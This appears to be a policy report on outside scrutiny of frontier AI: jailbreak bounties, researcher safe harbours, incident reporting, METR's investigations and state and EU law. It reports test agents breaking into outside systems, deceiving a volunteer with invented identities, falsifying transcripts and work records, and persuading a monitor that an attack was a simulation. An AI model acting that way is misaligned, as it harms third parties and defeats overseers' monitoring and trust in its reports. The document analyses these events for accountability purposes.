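Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so a shorter test would have made the filters look stronger. Anthropic reported that its marking software had refused to grade about 1% of answers, and 10% of the answers to one question, though it calculated that regrading would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal would struggle to find out, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, when it would normally have responded to attacks.

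Most published accounts contain less. Longpre and colleagues complain that outsiders usually can't reproduce what companies report about their internal red teaming. Readers also may not know how much work outside red teamers did. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to call on, and some may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A company has good reason to keep successful attacks secret, but it could publish the hours worked, the access given and the dates of any fixes without helping an attacker.

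### How bounties work

Twitter ran an early bounty for finding bias in the summer of 2021. Users had complained that its software for cropping photographs favoured white faces, so Twitter released the code and offered a top prize of $3,500 to whoever best demonstrated a harm. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won by making small changes to computer-generated faces and recording which versions the software rated higher. These tended to look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter had largely stopped using the software by then, so it risked little by releasing the code. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, lost that job when Elon Musk cut Twitter's staff in 2022.

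Today's safety bounties work much like software bug bounties. The company sets the scope, a researcher submits a report, and staff triage it by checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. The company then decides what to pay and what the researcher may disclose.

Bounty programmes can be narrow in scope. OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March that covers attacks that let an outsider take control of someone's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways around account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI invites selected researchers to look for some of these in private programmes. Google's bounty for its AI products also excluded jailbreaks when it opened in October 2025. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays only for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Someone who found that a chatbot gave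 dangerous advice to suicidal users would have no clear claim to a reward from OpenAI or Anthropic, though OpenAI considers some other direct harms case by case.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI lets researchers use only their own test accounts as victims. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the reports and may pass them to each other. Anthropic gives the people it accepts free access to its latest model and filters, along with a set of harmful questions. It scores the answers they obtain against an internal grading guide and has sole discretion over whether to pay for a jailbreak.

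| Programme | Who can enter | Top award | What participants may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bias contest, 2021 | Anyone | $3,500 | The winning findings became public |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Open to the public | $7,500 | No terms in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI bio bounty | Applicants OpenAI accepts | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Applicants Anthropic accepts | $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they are in it, unless Anthropic agrees |

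The figure for OpenAI's public safety bounty comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The private awards have grown quickly. Anthropic raised its top award from $15,000 in an earlier programme to $25,000, and then to the present $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had a top award of $25,000, which OpenAI (2026) doubled in July when it made its biology bounty a continuing programme.

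Researchers can still earn more for security work than for safety work. OpenAI now pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional security flaw, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's security programme had rewarded 409 flaws in about three years when the safety bounty opened. The pay for safety work is also uncertain. Anthropic paid out $55,000 after its 2025 challenge, or about $15 for each hour participants spent on it, and nearly all of them earned nothing.

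If capable people know that a universal jailbreak earns $35,000 and nobody has collected the money for a year, the safeguards are probably hard to beat. But outsiders can draw that conclusion only if they know whether anyone has collected it. Anthropic describes its earlier bounties as successful, but its programme page lists no results, and participants are not allowed to disclose even the flaws that Anthropic has fixed. This secrecy removes much of the bounty's value as public evidence, even if the reports are useful to Anthropic.

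Anthropic is more open about ordinary software bugs. In its security bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish their findings and asks them to agree the timing with it. Researchers must wait for written confirmation before publishing, so the company could still delay publication, but it expects the flaws to become public eventually.

### Why safety flaws are harder to price

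Engineers can usually reproduce a reported software bug, find the faulty code and fix it. AI models are less predictable because the same input can produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary even more when a test covers several interacting agents.

OpenAI deals with this by accepting attacks that hijack an agent only if they work at least half the time. The rule keeps out flukes, but it also excludes some serious flaws. An attack that works only 20% of the time would not qualify, yet a criminal who tried it on ten people would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

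OpenAI also requires a clear way to fix the problem. According to ITPro, the company says it wants to reward bug fixes and can't pay for "general product improvements". This requirement is stricter than the 2020 proposal for safety bounties, and a researcher who finds a flaw too deep to fix easily could go unpaid.

Severity is also a matter of judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a model's answer would help a person make a weapon or only repeats what a search engine would find. Anthropic's challenge had written rules and set questions, yet the company described one of the four successful entries as borderline universal.

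An outside researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell. At an October 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out that a flaw in a model that other businesses build on affects their products as well as the developer's. He said that AI had nothing like the settled rules for reporting software flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes the workshop.

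Other speakers thought the difference was smaller. Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, said finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that ordinary secure programming would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Existing bounties could handle many of those, but the rest include the failures of judgement and behaviour that most concern safety researchers.

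### How testing can break the rules

A researcher who works outside a bounty programme may break the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that reveals safety flaws, such as getting past safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but the terms also let them close a researcher's account without giving a reason. The group knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

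Researchers also risk being sued under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who gets a chatbot to break its rules. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

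A ban is the more immediate threat, because it needs no court and stops all of a researcher's other work on that model. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder topics to avoid trouble or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without risking a ban. The group acknowledges that this evidence is informal. It comes from conversations among people who had gone ahead with the research, so it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

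Companies still make mistakes when they close accounts. In April 2026, after its staff reviewed an automated warning, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. It later restored them, and Belo's technology chief said the warning had apparently been a false positive, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. A safety researcher deliberately provoking a model would presumably set off more warnings than Belo, which wasn't doing safety research.

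In October a security researcher known as log4j reported that OpenAI had banned their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". Log4j had been writing about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, but denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit vulnerabilities. As of 28 October, OpenAI had not said what triggered the ban, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*.

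Some of Anthropic's rules do allow research. The company permits security testing if the system's owner has authorised it or it falls within a bounty. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that the company's new ban on sustained cruelty to Claude exempts "model testing and research". Each exemption covers only its own rule, so neither gives researchers general permission to test Claude's safeguards.

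### Safe harbours

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who research flaws in good faith. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, to treat their work as authorised, and to confirm their good faith if someone else sues. The technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, to offer a transparent appeal, and to reinstate anyone penalised by mistake. Both would cover any behaviour that the company's rules normally forbid, not just security bugs.

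The group's most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith, because it could then withdraw its protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. The group objected that Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith. Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 still contains the phrase, though the company says it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows its guidelines.

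*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another large group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company it might affect. The centre would help with Carlini's problem, since developers often train their models in similar ways and one flaw may affect several of them. At the 2024 workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face had presented a related scheme that included a way to settle disputes over whether something counts as a flaw.

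Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

The bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to waive some of their terms, to support researchers whom others sue and not to take legal action themselves, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). HackerOne says in its guidance that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not remove protection afterwards. However, companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne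 switches on its older one for security research by default in new programmes. A promise not to sue also does not stop an automated system from closing a researcher's account.

American officials have done less for AI safety research than for security research. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the computer fraud law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for racial bias may not count as security work. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that Congress encourages bounties and legal protection for security research but had not done the same for AI safety. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on AI bias and trustworthiness. It concluded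 that the main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts, not copyright law, which strengthens the case for a technical safe harbour.

### Could attackers use the protection?

Companies worry that attackers would pose as researchers. In 2026, Anthropic blocked several biology researchers who had hidden where they were and what they were working on. It could not tell whether their aims were harmless, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify a virus, which a legitimate scientist might also want.

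Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on what people do, regardless of who they are. Researchers would have to obey the law, keep to the systems in scope, avoid harming users or taking their data, and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone who concealed the purpose of the work and reported nothing would get no protection, and the promises would never cover criminal charges.

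This answer is convincing on lawsuits, since the risk of a civil claim is unlikely to deter someone who intends to build a weapon. It is weaker on accounts, because if a model has already given someone dangerous biological information, learning later that they acted in bad faith doesn't undo the disclosure.

For the technical safe harbour, the group therefore suggests letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to that institution and hold it responsible. Meta already shares some social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. The arrangement would still fail if developers worked only with a few friendly institutions, so the group wants a public research programme to help choose the institutions.

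OpenAI and Anthropic screen the people who enter their biology bounties, which is reasonable given the information participants are trying to extract. Either company could still publish how many universal jailbreaks participants found, how long they spent looking and when it fixed each one, without revealing how the jailbreaks worked.

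## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

Outside researchers may earn a reward for reporting a flaw in an AI model, but a company that reports its own failure can expect bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, while its rivals learn from the report. Suppose six developers each have one serious failure. Reporting it costs a developer $30 million in lost business and legal fees, and saves each of the other five $10 million. If all six report, each saves $50 million and loses $30 million, for a net gain of $20 million. But a developer that stays silent while the others report keeps the full $50 million, so all six may stay silent.

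### How aviation got people to report

Pilots once had a similar reason to hide their mistakes. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report errors and near misses in confidence. NASA runs it, because few pilots would confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA's staff remove identifying details before they share a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

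A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can demand records and examine wreckage, but it can't fine an airline or ground a plane. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers to help gather the facts, but the board alone determines the probable cause and publishes its findings. Courts may not use the board's report as evidence in a claim for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

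Anonymity would protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so a report without names could come from any of them. Only a few companies build frontier models, and people in the industry could probably guess which one a detailed report described. AI incidents can also be harder to notice than plane crashes, since an AI agent can break into a company's systems and go undetected for months.

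### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into systems outside their test environments during tests of their hacking skills. The owners of those systems had no part in the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Incident | Who noticed | When it became public | Who investigated |
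|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible | 21 July | OpenAI, with outside advisers; METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour |
| Anthropic models break into outside systems in four cases | Anthropic, while searching old test records | 30 July for three cases, and by the end of September for the fourth | Anthropic; METR agreed to investigate all four |
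| Anthropic and OpenAI models target real people and organisations during AISI's tests | AISI's security team | 4 August | AISI, which also planned a METR review |
| OpenAI models break into a website during tests by the contractor Irregular | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August | Irregular |
| A Meta model breaks into a company during tests with Irregular | Unclear from Meta's first statement | 5 August | Meta |

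The attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. In each of Anthropic's cases, the agent worked alone. The most serious behaviour in AISI's tests involved deceiving people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent invented several online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

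### Where reports are lost

Other companies can learn from an incident only if somebody notices it, recognises how serious it is, tells the people affected, finds out why it happened, publishes the findings and fixes the problem. The 2026 cases suggest that when an incident goes unreported, it is usually because nobody noticed it, though nobody can count unnoticed incidents.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, on 23 July. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. The search missed a fourth, from January, which also came to light because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the two victims the company had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

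OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its models had carried out the hack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Earlier signs described in OpenAI's technical report include unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. Better monitoring should help, though Anthropic found that one type of monitor it had recently built would have missed the company's most serious case, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the attack was only a simulation.

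Once a company notices a possible incident, it has to classify it. METR (2026) rates incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and how much it did to avoid detection. Neither is easy to judge from the agent's actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action doesn't prove a model has harmful aims, and that researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations.

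In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Its researchers then reran the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. A record with only the July explanation would therefore give the wrong cause.

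Notification was fairly quick once the companies knew. Anthropic contacted the victims of its first three break-ins three days after finding them. OpenAI (2026) reported that AISI detected its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. Less is known about Meta. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company when it had detected the break-in, when it had told the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency.

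In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered less serious. Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, according to The Insider, a Russian outlet citing Bloomberg. The Trump administration then told AI companies to notify anyone their models had affected and to fix the problems.

Developers also do not always disclose the incidents they discover. Shepparton News noted that Meta confirmed its break-in only after *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) had reported it from unnamed sources. Senator Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI (2026) cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". This is one person's remark, but it fits METR's findings. By May 2026, two months before OpenAI's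 disclosure, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

The companies and AISI have all announced remedies. AISI promised tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes the company made within a month of its first disclosure. Outsiders can seldom tell whether such measures work, but METR reported a useful check on 22 October. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.

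### Databases and legal duties

Some channels collect what is already public, and others require companies to report what only they know.

| Channel | What it covers | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Volunteer and staff editors at a nonprofit | None | Every accepted entry, with its sources |
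| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News coverage of harm or possible harm from AI | Nobody; software collects news articles | None | Summaries and links to articles |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
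| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's annual report |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | No routine publication |

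The AI Incident Database grew out of a 2020 Partnership on AI project. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to accept it and if it belongs with an existing incident. The database therefore depends on what journalists hear about and find interesting. For example, it could not have listed Anthropic's January break-in until Anthropic disclosed it. It is also likely to miss minor failures, repeated failures that are no longer news, and events in places or languages its contributors don't follow.

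The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also relies on the press, and its software adds errors. Its monitor has at least three entries for the single break-in by Meta's model. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines it with an unrelated court order for Meta to pay $567 million, and records actual harm. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems. A researcher who counted entries would get three incidents instead of one, and would learn little about how bad it was. In 2025 the OECD also published a common framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that governments could compare their records. The framework would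 help most if trained people filled it in.

Legal duties can reach information that never gets into the press, but California's definition would probably have missed most of the 2026 break-ins. It covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
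- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The break-ins are not known to have caused any deaths or injuries. The last situation might fit OpenAI's agents, which looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, but OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

A break-in is more likely to count as a reportable incident in Europe. The EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Companies that sign the code must send updates until they have resolved the incident. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the duty to report in the EU's AI Act still applies to it. However, the act covers models that companies put on the European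 market, and about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model OpenAI never meant to release. Lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had to report what that model did.

All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic announced its first three break-ins six days after finding them, well within California's 15-day limit. Its January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months, and no deadline would have started in that time. A duty to keep test records and search them regularly might have helped where a shorter deadline would not, because it would apply before anyone knew there was something to report.

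### What METR asked for and what it obtained

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It said independent researchers should lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. Investigators would establish which models were involved, what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the company's planned remedies would address it.

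METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The proposal also covers publication. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

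| | METR's proposal | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Scope | Behaviour, causes and remedies | Seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July | Four break-ins, with records from other periods too |
| Models | All those involved | No access to the main model | Under discussion in July |
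| Staff | Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation the day after the proposal came out. Six of the investigation's seven questions resembled ones METR had suggested, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. METR's team could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had shut down, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers.

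The team originally planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a further set of 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first. Wijk and colleagues substantially expanded and revised their report after each visit. They estimated that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. OpenAI's cooperation made a real difference, because a report written after the planned two days would have been much weaker.

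The team had the records but found them hard to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that the team took some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The team found no sign that it had lied, but couldn't rule it out. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which made some of the evidence unreliable.

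Anthropic's agreement with METR looks stronger on paper, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. By 5 November, METR's list of publications included no report on the four break-ins. METR released a study of Anthropic's research that day, but The Indian Express pointed out that this was a separate project.

### When the company decides the scope

METR's work at OpenAI is a fair test of voluntary investigation, because the investigators were competent and the company was helpful. It produced a detailed public account of what the agents had done and why. Readers could not learn much from it about OpenAI's own conduct, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans for remedies. They had also agreed to leave out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

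OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as METR's report. By 9 September, outside researchers with no special access to OpenAI had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The official investigators had not been asked to look for such activity. According to Blumenthal, the researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had acted to cut off access.

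Blumenthal accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the investigation and, citing *The New York Times*, of limiting METR to a single week of data. The period in scope was 18 days, and OpenAI provided more data when METR asked for it, but nearly all the transcripts came from one week. Even if OpenAI's redactions hid nothing important to METR's conclusions, readers may still have a poor picture of the incident, because a company that helps to set an investigation's questions can steer it away from unfavourable findings and so have less need to redact them.

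An investigator could reduce this problem by publishing the questions the company refused as well as those it accepted. METR did much of this by listing the topics from its proposal that the investigation left out. But the questions on those topics remained unanswered, and METR had no power to require answers.

### Proposals for a public investigator

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted in Common Dreams, criticise the voluntary approach and argue that no American agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face. They propose a federal body that could compel testimony and documents from companies, examine the AI systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR.

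Other proposals would strengthen checks before an incident or let an existing body investigate afterwards. In his letter, Blumenthal promotes his bill for mandatory independent audits. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparison with aviation, where Boeing would not be the only judge of whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. Such laws might prevent some incidents, but a yearly audit is no substitute for an accident investigation. Congress can subpoena witnesses, and a Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack (midian182, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, TechSpot). But Congress has few staff who could analyse a thousand transcripts. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models, but it also enforces the rules, so a company that speaks frankly to it may be giving it evidence to use against the company.

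American aviation keeps its accident investigator separate from its regulator, partly because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to a crash. AISI's incident is a good argument for doing the same with AI. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved, and had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It reported this openly and asked METR for an outside review, but a public investigator housed inside AISI would have had to judge its own colleagues.

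A new investigator would also need the right to open a case without waiting for the developer to report an incident. Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI knew what its models had done, and the public first heard about Meta's break-in from a news site.

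## Legal duties, licensed verifiers and enforcement

METR could publish a list of the questions that OpenAI left out of its investigation, but it could not make OpenAI answer them. A legislature can give somebody the power to compel answers. It can also hold a company to a promise after its managers have changed their minds, and punish the company for describing its safety work falsely. The laws passed so far do each of these things only in part.

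### What the law fixes and what it leaves to the company

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A company covered by the law must keep a framework, but it can change the promises in it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. SB 53 would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause much as it did in February 2026.

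The state enforces wording that the company chose, so vague wording can protect the company in court as well as in public. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that threshold and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. An attorney general who took up such a case would first have to persuade a court of their reading of the framework.

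SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception would protect a developer that honestly underestimated a risk, but not one whose managers had seen test results showing the risk. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to find out what the managers knew, which usually requires internal records.

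European officials may get much closer access to AI models than OpenAI's outside assessors got after months of negotiation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, and in March 2026 the Commission drafted detailed rules for doing so. Under the draft, its evaluators could demand a model's weights, inspect the servers it runs on and have any level of access the company gives its own employees. They could also make the company switch off logging that would let it follow the tests.

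In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but found gaps in the draft. It did not require evaluators to declare conflicts of interest or the Commission to publish their findings. Without a change, the public could learn less from a compulsory European evaluation than from METR's voluntary reviews of Anthropic. Under the draft, the Commission would also consider an expert's ties to the industry over only the previous 12 months, whereas the EU's medicines agency looks back three years. Because so few people can do the work, the institute proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028 and tightening the rules after that.

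### California, New York and the European Union compared

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. Safety duties apply to the most capable, as a rule those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. |
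| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | A summary of the training data. Under the code, full safety documents go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets summaries where needed. |
| Outside assessment | Not compulsory, but companies must say how far they used outsiders | Not compulsory | The code expects it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator |
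| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three laws have similar core requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus that developers should write, publish and follow safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. The laws differ mostly in the last rows of the table. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of its turnover. If skipping some tests earned the company an extra $200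 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. Prosecutors might count several violations, and bad publicity would also hurt the company, but the American fines are small for companies of this size. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the law's publishing and reporting duties.

The American laws reach further than the European rules on models that companies use internally. The European definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as METR notes in its guide to these laws. California makes large developers send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Officials read these summaries, but the public does not, and nobody outside the company has to check them.

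According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois has gone further by introducing annual independent audits of whether developers comply, starting in 2028.

### What California added on audits

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors but do not oblige any developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* makes clear. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the mistaken impression that the laws made audits compulsory.

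AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of whether an AI company's controls meet California law. A registered auditor may not check its own earlier work, or take on a client if a financial or business interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for what is being audited. Its report must describe the audit's limits and say whether the company followed its own safety standards, and it must keep its records for ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

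These rules would raise the question of whether Accenture could audit Anthropic's compliance in California, since it also sells Claude to its customers. They would cause less trouble for METR, whose founder left OpenAI in 2022. They do not appear to stop a company from choosing and paying its auditor, so the hope of repeat work could still influence the auditor.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. Auditors who can show the state that they know how to assess AI risks may become independent verification organisations, or IVOs. They must report every year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. A developer audited under the law gets a modest benefit if it is later sued over harm from its model. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which probably means a court may treat it as a sign that the developer took care, but need not.

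On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, so that the register and the rules for IVOs should both be ready during 2027. The order also asked experts whether California should go further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the ideas, which include:

- placing an IVO inside each frontier company;
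- having an IVO verify the frameworks and risk assessments that companies already file;
- requiring an emergency shut-off for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing;
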